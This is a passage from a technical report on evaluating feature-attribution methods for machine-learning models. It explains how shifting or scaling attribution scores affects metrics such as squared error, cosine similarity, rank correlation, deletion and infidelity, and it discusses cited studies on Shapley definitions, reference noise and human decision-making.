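Grouping makes the comparison fair but hides how an attribution divides credit within a group. If a group of two features contributed 6, scores of (3, 3) and (10, −4) match that contribution equally well. With enough overlapping terms, all the features fall into one group and only the total is left to check. Any attribution that satisfies efficiency passes that check, and any other passes once the difference between the total and the sum of its scores is split equally among the features. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore used only learned models with more than one group.

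### Human annotation

Annotators mark the words or image regions they consider relevant. This takes annotators' time rather than computation, and it works for models of any size. But as Carmichael and Scheirer argue, agreement with annotators measures whether an explanation is plausible to people, not whether it describes the model.

An image test in XAI-Units illustrates the difference, although software rather than a person marks the relevant region. The network classifies a shape placed on a textured background. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, the method DeepLIFT placed 94% of its attribution inside the shape. When some shapes usually came with particular backgrounds, the figure fell to 52%, even though the network's average accuracy was higher (93% instead of 86%). The network had learned to use the background, so an attribution that stayed inside the shape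 would have matched the marked region but misdescribed the network.

A marked region also shows which pixels matter but not how much, so it provides no exact scores for fitting a shift or a scale.

### How the definition fixes the answer

A single model and input have many sets of exact Shapley values, because the experimenter chooses the values that replace absent features. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show how much the results depend on this choice.

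In one of their examples, a model multiplies two yes-or-no features, so its output is 1 only if both are 1. Half the rows in the data are (0, 0), the other half are (1, 1), and the input to explain is (1, 1). Suppose we fill in missing values from whole rows drawn from the data. With no features present, the average output is 0.5. With one present, the other equals 1 half the time, so the average is still 0.5. With both present, the output is 1. A feature therefore adds nothing if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, and its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The table repeats the calculation for two other ways of filling in missing values and adds an invented estimate, (0.4, 0.4), to show what one shift does under each.

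| What replaces absent features | Exact scores | Squared error of the estimate | Squared error after adding 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Whole rows from the data | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.125 |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.001 | 0.031 |

The same shift makes the estimate exact under the first definition, almost triples the error under the second and multiplies the error by 25 under the third. Splitting the efficiency gap equally avoids this problem only if the required total comes from the same definition as the reference. The required totals under the three definitions are 1, 0.5 and 0.75.

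Two definitions can also give the same total but divide it differently between the features. In another example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model squares the feature $y$ and ignores the feature $x$. At the input $x=5$, $y=5$, the output is 25, and the average output is 2.5. If missing values are drawn from the whole dataset, $y$ gets all of the 22.5 difference and $x$ gets nothing. The conditional definition draws missing values only from rows that match the input on the features that are present. In these data, $x$ equals 5 only when $y$ does, so setting $x$ to 5 also determines the output, and each feature gets 11.25.

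The scores (0, 22.5) have a squared error of 253 against the conditional reference, and no shift can lower it. An oracle scale lowers it to 127 by halving every score. The halved scores no longer have the right total under either definition, whereas the original scores were exactly right under one of them. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same kind of disagreement between definitions in practice. Their linear model of diabetes progression did not use seven of its ten features, but the conditional definition gave those features nonzero scores.

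Changing the reference input can have a similar effect. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, simulated data in which one feature, with an average of 2, adds its own value to the outcome. Its score should average 2 if the reference input is all zeros and 0 if it is the feature averages. A second feature, which averages 0, should have the same scores in both cases. Integrated gradients scores changed in this way when Koenen and Wright changed the reference input. Each feature's scores shift by a constant, but the constant differs between features, so the change can reorder them, and adding one number to every score cannot undo it.

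They conclude that different reference inputs cause most of the disagreement between attribution methods. But their simulations left out interactions and correlated features, the conditions under which definitions of a feature's absence differ most.

### Noise in the reference

If the reference comes from sampling, some of the measured error belongs to the reference itself. Let the reference score of item $i$ be $\phi_i+\varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero, has variance $s_i^2$ and is independent of the attribution. The expected squared error is then

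$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i(\phi_i+\varepsilon_i-a_i)^2=\sum_i(\phi_i-a_i)^2+\sum_i s_i^2 .$$

Perfect scores would still have an average measured error of $\sum_i s_i^2$, and no method whose errors are independent of the noise can do better on average. Suppose there are four features and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. The minimum is then 4 × 0.5², or 1. If an old method has a true squared error of 2 and a new one has 1, their measured errors average 3 and 2, so halving the true error reduces the average measured error by only a third.

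Using four times as many samples for the reference cuts the floor to a quarter. An experimenter can estimate the floor by computing the reference twice with separate random draws, summing the squared differences over the features, and halving the result. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that sampling can also introduce bias, which this estimate does not detect.

Noise in the reference makes an oracle shift look slightly better than it is, because the shift also fits the average of the noise. If the noise is independent and equally large for every feature, the measured error is too low by $s^2$, one feature's share of the floor. That is a quarter of the floor with four features and negligible with a thousand. A Kernel SHAP reference does not have this problem, because its scores have the right sum by construction. Its noise therefore sums to zero, and splitting the gap equally is still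 the best shift.

A more serious problem arises if the method and its reference share random draws, for example when the reference is a longer run that includes the method's own samples. The two then share some of their error, so the measured error can fall below the floor.

### Exact scores and human decisions

Scores that closely match their reference may still be of little use to readers. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight definitions of Shapley values in a study of risk assessment. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews on five datasets, one of which contained real card payments. For each definition, the scores came from a neural network trained to produce the Shapley values. Participants saw the model's risk score. Except in a control condition, they also saw short written reasons and a bar chart of the four features with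 the largest attributions. They decided whether the case was a risk, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

No definition reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times those without an explanation, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Confidence rose under several definitions, however. The odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times as high with the conditional definition and 1.49 times as high when the feature averages were the reference input. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that such explanations could encourage automation bias, or undue reliance on a machine's output.

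Automatic measures of quality also predicted the ratings poorly. Explanations made with an all-zero reference input did best on a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring features and tracks how uncertain the model becomes, but participants found them the least clear. Explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although many researchers assume they are easier to use.

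The accuracy estimates are imprecise. For the definition with the highest odds, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a useful improvement is still possible. The study also did not vary how closely the scores matched their references. It measured the match only to check the networks. The network and its reference agreed on the top feature about 90% of the time with an all-zero reference input, but only 63% of the time for the conditional definition, which raised confidence most. The audit therefore casts doubt on the value of even exact Shapley explanations to an analyst, but it did not test whether a close approximation helps more than a rough one.

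### Exact scores and causal effects

Xie and Al-Moubayed's study, from October 2026, includes an attribution with no approximation error at all. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal activations as a combination of 32,768 features, of which only a fraction are active at once. On these features they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a film review is positive. The exact Shapley value of feature $j$ for such a probe is

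$$\phi_j=w_j\,(x_j-\mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight and $\mu_j$ is the feature's average in a background sample. They averaged these scores over 2,000 sentences. Then they steered 116 features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The table gives the rank correlations with these effects.

| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
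|---|---|---|
| Exact SHAP scores | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |

The exact scores only weakly predicted how much a feature mattered and did not predict the direction of its effect. The raw weights, which require no computation, predicted direction much better.

One reason for the poor match is that SHAP explains the probe, while steering acts on GPT-2. A feature can help the probe recognise a positive review without making GPT-2 favour either word. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because people use such attributions to learn about the language model. But the weights come from the same probe, so this difference cannot fully explain the poor match.

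The formula suggests another explanation. Averaged over many sentences, the SHAP score is the weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's average in those sentences and its average in the background sample. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign largely random, which makes the sign of the score largely random too. Steering always increases the feature, and the sign of the weight is the probe's prediction for an increase. On this reading, the averaged SHAP scores were exact but measured something other than the effect of steering. Scores for single sentences did somewhat better. Among active features, their correlation with the direction of ablation effects was 0.144, compared with −0.311 for the averaged scores.

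The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of significant results. Four of the eight tests with the linear probe remained significant after correction for multiple testing, but three of the four are the same result, because SHAP and two gradient methods give identical scores for a linear model. When Xie and Al-Moubayed drew 20 features at random ten times, no result remained significant after correction, although the average correlations were similar (0.264 for SHAP on size and 0.320 for the weights on direction). The study covers one model, one layer and one task.

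Using one attribution method as the reference for another is risky, because the two can agree and both be wrong. With a nonlinear probe, SHAP and the two gradient methods no longer coincided, but their rankings still correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. None of the three predicted the direction of the steering effects.

Xie and Al-Moubayed then edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. When they added a short clause with a sentiment word, SHAP scores for the edited sentence ranked a feature that had responded to the edit above another feature chosen at random 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentiment word, the figure was 52%, hardly better than chance. A method can therefore look good or bad depending on which edits the reference contains.

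### When exact agreement is the right test

Exact agreement is still a valid test of a method that claims only to approximate a defined quantity with less computation. Suppose a bank has decided to report Shapley values under a particular definition and needs them within milliseconds, so it uses a fast network to reproduce the slow calculation. The distance between the two results measures how well the network does this, while the value of the reports to analysts depends on the bank's choice of definition. Attribution patching can be tested in the same way, since it is meant to predict the results of activation patching. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues rely on the same reasoning when they compare definitions, because they can credit a difference to the definitions only if the networks reproduce each one well.

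Checking for agreement can also expose errors in software, whether or not the attribution method helps its users. One classifier in XAI-Units has features that cannot affect its predictions, so their correct scores are zero. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the widely used Captum library, gave them large scores, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to a normalisation step. Captum applied it when explaining the class probabilities, whereas the original method applies it to the raw outputs from which the network computes those probabilities. Correcting this reduced the error to zero.

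If the claim is that a method approximates a reference explanation better, a shifted or scaled version of the original attribution is a direct alternative. It approximates the same quantity and, once the correction is known, takes one addition or multiplication per score. A claim that the method explains the model better needs different evidence, such as measured effects on the model itself or better decisions by people who read the scores.

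## Which metrics respond to a shift or a scale

Shifting or scaling the original attribution scores gives a useful baseline only if it can change the metric's result. Some common metrics give the shifted or scaled scores exactly the same result as the originals, so a new method cannot beat the original on them just by correcting a constant offset or a wrong overall size. On other metrics, a single addition or multiplication can improve the result greatly.

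### Absolute and squared error

The mean absolute error is the average of $|r_i|$, and the mean squared error is the average of $r_i^2$, where $r_i$ is the residual of item $i$. Both compare the lists score by score, so a shift or a scale changes both. In the half-size attribution from earlier, the exact scores are (4, 2, 1, −1), the original scores are (2, 1, 0.5, −0.5), and splitting the efficiency gap equally gives (2.75, 1.75, 1.25, 0.25). This shift lowers the mean absolute error from 1.0 to 0.75 and the mean squared error from 1.375 to 0.8125.

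The best correction depends on which error the experimenter wants to lower. For absolute error the best shift, as before, is the median residual. The best scale is also a median, because

$$\sum_i|\phi_i-ka_i|=\sum_i|a_i|\,\left|\frac{\phi_i}{a_i}-k\right| ,$$

provided no original score is zero. The minimum is at the weighted median of the ratios $\phi_i/a_i$, with the sizes of the original scores as weights. A single badly wrong ratio moves it less than it moves the least-squares factor.

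Squared error has the advantage that it splits exactly into parts. Let $\bar a$ and $\bar\phi$ be the averages of the original and exact scores, $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_\phi$ their standard deviations, and $\rho$ their Pearson correlation. The mean squared error is the squared average residual plus the variance of the residuals, which is $\sigma_\phi^2+\sigma_a^2-2\rho\sigma_a\sigma_\phi$. Completing the square gives

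$$\frac1d\sum_i r_i^2=\underbrace{(\bar\phi-\bar a)^2}_{\text{offset}}+\underbrace{(\sigma_a-\rho\,\sigma_\phi)^2}_{\text{size mismatch}}+\underbrace{(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_\phi^2}_{\text{unexplained}} .$$

A shift can remove the offset, and a scale followed by a shift can also remove the size mismatch. Neither can reduce the unexplained part. If the exact scores satisfy efficiency, the offset part is $(G/d)^2$, where $G$ is the efficiency gap. For the three apartment estimates at the start of the report, the split in squared thousands of euros is as follows.

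| Estimate | Mean squared error | Offset | Size mismatch | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All too high | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Half size | 218.8 | 1.6 | 217.2 | 0 |
| Mixed errors | 87.5 | 0 | 2.8 | 84.7 |

The half-size estimate has a small offset because halving the scores also halves their average, which is not zero here. The size mismatch compares $\sigma_a$ with $\rho\sigma_\phi$ rather than $\sigma_\phi$, so noisy scores with exactly the right spread count as too large, since shrinking them would lower the squared error.

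Publishing this split for the old and new methods would often show, without a separate baseline, whether the new method goes beyond shifting or scaling the original scores. If the new method lowers only the first two parts, an affine correction could do the same.

### Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists of scores:

$$\cos(a,\phi)=\frac{\sum_i a_i\phi_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i\phi_i^2}} .$$

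Multiplying every $a_i$ by a positive number multiplies the numerator and denominator of the cosine by that number, so the cosine stays the same. Adding a number to every $a_i$ generally changes the cosine.

The cosine also determines how much error a scale can remove. Putting the earlier least-squares factor $k^*$ into the squared error gives

$$\sum_i(\phi_i-k^*a_i)^2=\sum_i\phi_i^2-\frac{\left(\sum_i\phi_ia_i\right)^2}{\sum_ia_i^2}=\left(1-\cos^2(a,\phi)\right)\sum_i\phi_i^2 .$$

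After the best scale, then, the remaining squared error is the squared length of the reference times one minus the squared cosine.

Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting each list's average from its scores, so shifts don't change it either. For any scale $k$, the best shift makes the residuals average zero, so the same derivation applies to the centred lists. It gives the same remainder as the best affine correction, $(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_\phi^2$ per item, which is the unexplained part of the split above. Both results assume that the cosine or correlation is positive. If it is negative, the best positive factor is as close to zero as possible, which shrinks the differences between the scores to almost nothing.

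Comparing two methods by cosine on one input is therefore equivalent to comparing their squared errors after multiplying each by its own oracle scale. If the original has a cosine of 0.8 and the new method 0.9, their squared errors at those scales are 36% and 19% of the reference's squared length. No scaling of the original can match the new method at its oracle scale, so a scaled baseline would add nothing to the comparison. Under Pearson correlation, an affine baseline would add nothing either.

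Cosine similarity ignores errors in scale for both methods. The new method may therefore have a higher cosine than the original and still have a larger error in its raw scores, if those are badly out of scale. Averaging cosines over a thousand inputs in effect allows each method a different scale for each input, whereas a fitted correction would use one scale for all of them.

In the running example, the shift that lowers both errors also lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.944. Doubling the original scores removes all the squared error, but after the shift even the best scale leaves a squared error of 2.39. The Pearson correlation is 1 before and after the shift. The shift therefore helps a reader who uses the scores as they are but harms one who intends to rescale them.

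Some papers normalise the scores before computing an error, which can make the error equivalent to one of these measures. If both lists of scores are scaled to have Euclidean norm 1, the squared distance between them is $2(1-\cos)$, where $\cos$ is their cosine similarity. Rescaling each list to run from 0 to 1, as is common when drawing heatmaps, removes any shift or positive scaling before the comparison.

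### Whether the offset means anything

Cosine similarity can fail badly when the offset is arbitrary. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) studied metrics for verbal descriptions of neurons, such as "responds to dogs". Each metric compares a neuron's activations on many inputs with labels for whether the concept is present. They tested the metrics on neurons with known concepts by checking whether correct neuron–concept pairs scored higher than incorrect ones. Their summary measure, the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), is 1 for perfect separation and close to 0 for guessing.

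They then added 1 to every activation of the concept neurons in a bird classifier. The AUPRC of cosine similarity collapsed, while every other metric they tested kept exactly the same value. (Their text gives the fall as 99.07% to 0.93%, their table as 89.85% to 4.43%.)

Adding a constant to a neuron's activations can change which label has the highest cosine similarity to them. Suppose the activations on four images are (1, 0, 0, 0), and only the first image shows a dog. The cosine is 1 with the label "dog", (1, 0, 0, 0), and 0.5 with the label "animal", (1, 1, 1, 1). Adding 1 to the activations gives (2, 1, 1, 1). The cosine with "dog" falls to 0.76 and the cosine with "animal" rises to 0.94, so the wrong label now scores higher.

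Oikarinen and colleagues recommend Pearson correlation instead, because the next layer can absorb the average activation into a constant, so the average has no function of its own. They added the number to activations. The same arithmetic applies to attribution scores, but their reason for ignoring the offset often does not. Shapley values, for example, must add up to a known total, so an offset makes them wrong, and a metric that ignores the offset misses this error.

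Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, study training-data attribution for people who have only the finished model. Their reference comes from training the model a little further with one example left out and recording the loss on a test input. They preferred cosine because they wanted a metric that depends on the signs and relative sizes of the scores but not on their overall scale. They note that cosine is more demanding than Pearson, which also ignores a constant added to all the scores.

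That choice caused problems in their experiments when the reference scores had an offset. At first they computed these scores by subtracting the loss after further training on the full data. On two of the six datasets, one on incomes and one on film reviews, this shifted all the reference scores by a constant that varied between stages of training, and the cosines became very noisy. For their main results they subtracted the average over the left-out examples instead, which centres the reference scores at zero.

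Centring only the reference has a side effect. The cosine becomes

$$\rho\,\sqrt{1-\frac{\bar a^2}{\tfrac1d\sum_i a_i^2}} ,$$

which is the Pearson correlation times a penalty for any attribution whose average is not zero. Subtracting an attribution's own average removes the penalty, and this takes no reference scores at all. A new method that beats an old one on this metric should therefore also beat the old one with its average removed.

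### Pooling scores from many inputs

A shift leaves Pearson correlation unchanged only if it is the same for every item in the calculation. Suppose two inputs both have the exact scores (4, 2, 1, −1), and an attribution is 3 too high on the first and 3 too low on the second. Within each input the correlation is 1. Across all eight items it is 0.52, because the two offsets add variance to the attribution that the exact scores lack. Shifting each input's attribution separately, as the equal split does, would bring the pooled correlation back to 1.

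Pooling can also make agreement look better than it is. If the exact scores are much higher on some inputs than on others, an attribution that matches only these differences can have a high pooled correlation even if it ranks the items within each input at random.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) give one example where grouping matters and one where it hardly does. They asked whether an open language model can stand in for a closed one in explanations. On yes-or-no questions, they recorded each model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. They then deleted one sentence at a time and took the change in log-odds as that sentence's attribution.

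The log-odds themselves had a squared Pearson correlation of 0.66 between Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o over all questions, but only 0.42 among questions with the answer "true" and 0.35 among those with the answer "false". Much of the agreement over all questions came from the two models giving the same answers.

For the attributions, the median over pairs of models was 0.451, pooled over 27,516 text segments from 3,270 prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average attribution changed the median by less than 0.05. The small effect makes sense because each attribution is a difference between two log-odds for the same prompt, so anything that raises both equally cancels. This cancellation isn't guaranteed for scores from a network trained to predict attributions, so the check, which takes one subtraction per input, is still worth running on other scores despite the result of Chlenski and colleagues.

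### Ranks, top items and absolute values

Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Shifting the scores or scaling them by a positive constant preserves their order, so the Spearman correlation doesn't change. Neither does top-$k$ overlap, the share of the $k$ items with the highest exact scores that are also among the $k$ highest in the attribution. A correction can therefore lower the error of attribution patching without changing its top-ten recall.

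A metric can ignore shifts and scales and still be poor. When Oikarinen and colleagues scored neurons with known concepts, Spearman correlation had an average AUPRC of 0.09, compared with 0.88 for Pearson. Most inputs neither activate a given neuron nor contain its concept, so the order among these irrelevant inputs dominates the ranks. Attributions over thousands of model components also have mostly near-zero scores. However, the problem does not always arise. Wei and colleagues scored 50 to 100 training examples per test input on most datasets and found that Spearman correlation grouped the methods much as cosine did.

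A shift can change the ranking if the researcher ranks items by absolute value, which is common when a strong negative effect matters as much as a positive one. In the too-low attribution from earlier, (3, 1, 0, −2), the first and fourth features have the largest absolute values. Adding 1 gives the exact scores, (4, 2, 1, −1), which put the first two features on top. The top-2 overlap by absolute value rises from one half to 1, and the Spearman correlation of the absolute values rises from 0.63 to 1. Scaling doesn't change this ranking, because it multiplies all the absolute values by the same factor.

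The absolute value is sometimes part of the method itself. The benchmark in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) defines the simplest saliency map as the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel. Adding a constant to the gradient before taking the absolute value can change how the pixels rank, but adding it to the finished map cannot. A paper that tests a shifted saliency map should state whether it added the constant before or after this step.

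### Deletion and insertion

Exact scores do not exist for many image models, so researchers often test an attribution on the model's behaviour. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, define the deletion score as

$$\frac1L\sum_{k=1}^{L}f\!\left(x_{(k)}\right),$$

where $x_{(k)}$ is the input after replacing the $k$ highest-scoring features with a neutral value. A low result is good, since the output should fall quickly once the important features are gone. Insertion works the other way: it starts from a blank input and restores the highest-scoring features first, so a high result is good.

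Deletion and insertion use the attribution only to rank the features. Unless the ranking is by absolute value, shifting the scores or multiplying them by a positive constant changes neither the ranking nor the result, so a method cannot win on these metrics because its scores have a better offset or scale.

The ranking of methods by deletion can, however, depend on the neutral value that replaces the deleted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, with replacements that included zeros, averages, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking changed considerably from one replacement to another.

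They also show that this happens even in a linear model, where it should be clear which features matter. Suppose the output is $x_1+3x_2$ and the input is (4, 1). Replacing the first feature with zero lowers the output by 4, and replacing the second lowers it by 3, so the first matters more. If the test instead adds the same amount of noise to each feature in turn, the output changes three times as much for the second, so the second matters more. Picard and colleagues prove that with zeros, the best methods are those whose scores amount to weight times value, such as integrated gradients. With added noise, they conclude that the best methods are those that score by the gradient alone.

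Insertion gave much steadier rankings, but the researchers do not count this in its favour. About 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the classifier's training data, because the process starts from a blank picture. Methods therefore score well if they make the image resemble the training data within a few steps. For deletion, about 80% of the score came from images that were still fairly ordinary. None of the standard ways of replacing pixels both removed the information and kept the image ordinary.

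Gevaert and colleagues are less worried about the replacement value. On ImageNet, they computed each metric with a constant, a blurred and a random replacement, found correlations of 0.54 to 0.92 between the versions, and concluded that the versions are largely redundant. But these correlations are over images, averaged over methods. They could be high because every method does well on the same images under each replacement, even if the ranking of the methods changes. Gevaert and colleagues also stopped deletion at 15% of the pixels, which keeps the images closer to normal. The two studies are therefore compatible, and the result of Picard and colleagues is more relevant for choosing between methods.

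### Infidelity

Infidelity uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The experimenter perturbs the input at random by an amount $I$, uses the attribution to predict the change in output, and averages the squared error of the prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\Bigl(\sum_j a_jI_j-\bigl[f(x)-f(x-I)\bigr]\Bigr)^2\right].$$

For infidelity, the scores must be effects per unit of input. If every feature equals 1 and its reference value is 0, these are the same as ordinary contributions, and removing one random feature at a time makes infidelity the mean squared error between the scores and the single-feature effects. Scaling the scores multiplies the predicted changes, and shifting them by $c$ adds $c\sum_jI_j$ to each predicted change, where $I_j$ is the perturbation of feature $j$, so either can change the result.

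Many studies, including that of Gevaert and colleagues, first multiply the attribution by the factor $\beta$ that minimises infidelity. They do this to make methods with different units comparable. With $p$ for the predicted change and $q$ for the actual one, the earlier derivation applies again, now with perturbations in place of items:

$$\min_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\left[(\beta p-q)^2\right]=\left(1-\cos^2(p,q)\right)\mathbb{E}\left[q^2\right].$$

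Infidelity with optimal scaling therefore stays the same when the scores are scaled, but can change when they are shifted. It also stays the same when every sign is reversed, because the scaling factor $\beta$ can be negative. An attribution that has the sign of every feature's effect wrong gets the same result as the one with every sign corrected.

The choice of perturbation also affects how infidelity responds to scaling. One version in Gevaert and colleagues' study replaces the whole image with random noise around zero. As the noise gets weaker, all the perturbations become nearly the same, and plain infidelity becomes the squared error of a single total, much like a check of the efficiency gap. One scaling factor can always correct a single total, so with optimal scaling and very weak noise, almost any attribution would look perfect.

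A related metric, faithfulness correlation or Sensitivity-$n$, needs neither kind of correction. It removes random sets of $n$ features and takes the Pearson correlation between the sum of their scores and the drop in output. Adding $c$ to every score adds $nc$ to every sum, which doesn't change the correlation as long as all the sets have the same size. Nishankar and colleagues report that the metric did little to separate 13 attribution methods. On large images, a hundred random sets of pixels are a tiny sample of the possible ones, and Gevaert and colleagues got a clearer signal by removing whole segments of the image. But their formula for a segment's score averages the absolute scores of its pixels, which makes the result sensitive to shifts again.

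### When the criteria disagree

The metrics can rank attributions differently, even with a tiny model and no noise. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) built a model with four yes-or-no features and an output of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compared three attributions by infidelity and by two tests of the two highest-scoring features. Sufficiency is the drop in output when only those two features remain, and comprehensiveness is the drop when only those two are missing.

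| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is best on one metric, and shifting or scaling the scores does not make the metrics agree. The best shift for the second attribution adds 2 to every score and lowers its infidelity to 21.5, while the best scale lowers it to 24.1. Neither changes which two features rank first, so the other two columns stay the same.

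Shanklin and colleagues express eight published criteria in a common form, specifying which inputs each criterion compares, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how it combines the results. Shifting or scaling the signed scores can improve the result on only one of the eight, plain infidelity. Of the other seven, six use only the selection or order of the features, and faithfulness correlation uses the sizes of the scores but is unaffected by shifting or scaling them.

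They argue that the disagreements are not measurement errors, so better experiments would not remove them. An explanation is "faithful" if its claim about the model is accurate, but a list of scores does not specify the claim. The scores could be meant to predict how far the output will move, to rank features by importance, or just to pick out the top few. Which of these applies depends on how the explanation is used.

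The main case is consumer credit. American lenders that refuse an application must state the principal reasons, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed naming the few factors with the largest Shapley contributions. An error that adds the same amount to every contribution, or doubles them all, would not change the stated reasons, so a method that only removes such an error would not help the applicant. The error would matter to an analyst at the bank who reads the contributions as changes in the estimated risk. For that analyst, error or plain infidelity is the appropriate metric, and shifting or scaling the original scores is a necessary baseline.

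### The metrics side by side

The efficiency gap sometimes serves as a measure of quality. Both corrections change it, and the equal split always reduces it to zero, so a small gap is weak evidence for a new method.

The last two columns of the table below show each metric applied to the running example, the model $4x_1+2x_2+x_3-x_4$ with every feature equal to 1 and a reference input of zeros. Deletion and insertion go through all four features, and infidelity removes one feature at random. The middle columns are for signed scores unless the row specifies otherwise, and for a single input except in the row on pooling.

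| Metric | Can a shift change it? | Can a positive scale change it? | Half-size original | After the equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | yes | yes | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Mean squared error | yes | yes | 1.375 | 0.8125 |
| Cosine similarity | yes | no | 1 | 0.944 |
| Pearson correlation | no | no | 1 | 1 |
| Pearson, pooled over inputs | if it differs between inputs | if it differs between inputs | – | – |
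| Spearman correlation | no | no | 1 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap, signed | no | no | 1 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap, absolute values | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| Deletion | no | no | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Insertion | no | no | 5.75 | 5.75 |
| Infidelity | yes | yes | 1.375 | 0.8125 |
| Infidelity with optimal scaling | yes | no | 0 | 0.597 |
| Efficiency gap | yes | yes | 3 | 0 |

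## Designing a fair comparison

A fair comparison depends on whether the new method is supposed to get the order of the items right, the sizes of their scores, or both. For order, a rank metric on the signed scores is enough. The experimenter can skip the shifted and scaled versions of the original scores, because a shift or a positive scale doesn't change the ranks. For size, the comparison needs an error metric and must include those versions. A claim about both needs two separate results, since a method can be better on one and worse on the other.

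A method can look bad when the metric doesn't match its purpose. Zhang and Wang tested GIM, a method designed to capture interactions between features, on the effects of single attention heads. It did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, but they do not treat this as evidence against GIM in its intended use.

The two methods must also estimate the same quantity. Sarpong and Commey suggest some checks before anyone treats a difference between methods as a real disagreement. Both methods should explain the same output, use the same features, treat absent features the same way and start from the same reference input. The experimenter then measures each method's approximation error against a run with more computation.

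### The order of comparison

| Entry | Exact scores it needs | What a win by the new method would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores, or the same score for every item | none | The scores contain some information about the items |
| Scores that ignore the model, such as an edge filter | none | The scores reflect the model and not just the input |
| Original | none | The new method is an improvement of some kind |
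| Original with a shift | none if the required sum is known, otherwise a few | The gain is more than a constant offset |
| Original with a scale | none if the required sum is known, otherwise a few | The gain is more than a wrong overall size |
| Original with both | a few | The gain concerns individual items |
| New method with the same corrections | as for the original | – |

The last row is easy to forget. Suppose the original method has an error of 1.00, an affine correction lowers it to 0.70, and the new method has an error of 0.65. The new method looks only slightly better than the corrected original. But if an affine correction would lower the new method's error to 0.45, its scores contain much more information about individual items than one would conclude from the first comparison, and a user could apply the correction too.

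Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, ran a sequence of comparisons like this on image attribution methods. Integrated gradients usually starts from an all-black reference input and follows a straight line to the image. Some newer methods use a generative image model to choose a noise image as the reference input and a curved path from it to the image. If such a method beats integrated gradients, either change could be responsible, so Kavak and Wachinger undid the changes one at a time. They straightened the path, then swapped the noise images between inputs, and finally replaced them with ordinary random noise, which requires no generative model.

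They ran 48 tests of each step for each of two generative models, covering nine metrics and up to six combinations of dataset and classifier. With the first generative model, random noise and a straight line did significantly better than the full method in 40 tests and worse in none. With the second, they did better in 23 and worse in 5. Straightening the path alone had a less clear effect with the second model (10 better, 13 worse), so the curve may have helped there. But most of the published advantage over integrated gradients did not require a generative model.

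### Random scores and scores that ignore the model

Raw random numbers are too easy to beat on an error metric, because drawing bigger numbers can make their error arbitrarily large. A better control gives every item the same score, $T/d$, where $T$ is the required sum and $d$ is the number of items. For the exact scores (4, 2, 1, −1) from earlier, this control has a squared error of 13, compared with 5.5 for the half-size attribution.

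Random scores usually end up near the same control after a least-squares affine correction, because the fitted factor is close to zero. With few items, though, the fit can reduce the error by chance. If the factor cannot be negative, an oracle fit to normally distributed random scores removes on average a sixth of the error of 13 with four items, but only about half a percent of the corresponding error with a hundred.

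Random attributions can score high on metrics that check whether an attribution finds the object in an image. The pointing game, for example, counts a success when the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. In the images that Nishankar and colleagues used, the boxes covered 59% of the picture on average, so a random pixel would score 0.59. A plain gradient map scored 0.65 on one vision transformer, only 0.06 above random. Grad-CAM++, a method based on a network's internal feature maps, scored 0.97 on an older convolutional network but 0.49 on the transformer, which is worse than random.

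Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built an early benchmark with four controls that ignore the model: two edge detectors (the Sobel and Laplace filters), uniform random scores, and the image itself with negative values set to zero. They generated images of 64 × 64 pixels containing T- and L-shaped blocks, so they knew which pixels carried information about the class. There were four tasks:

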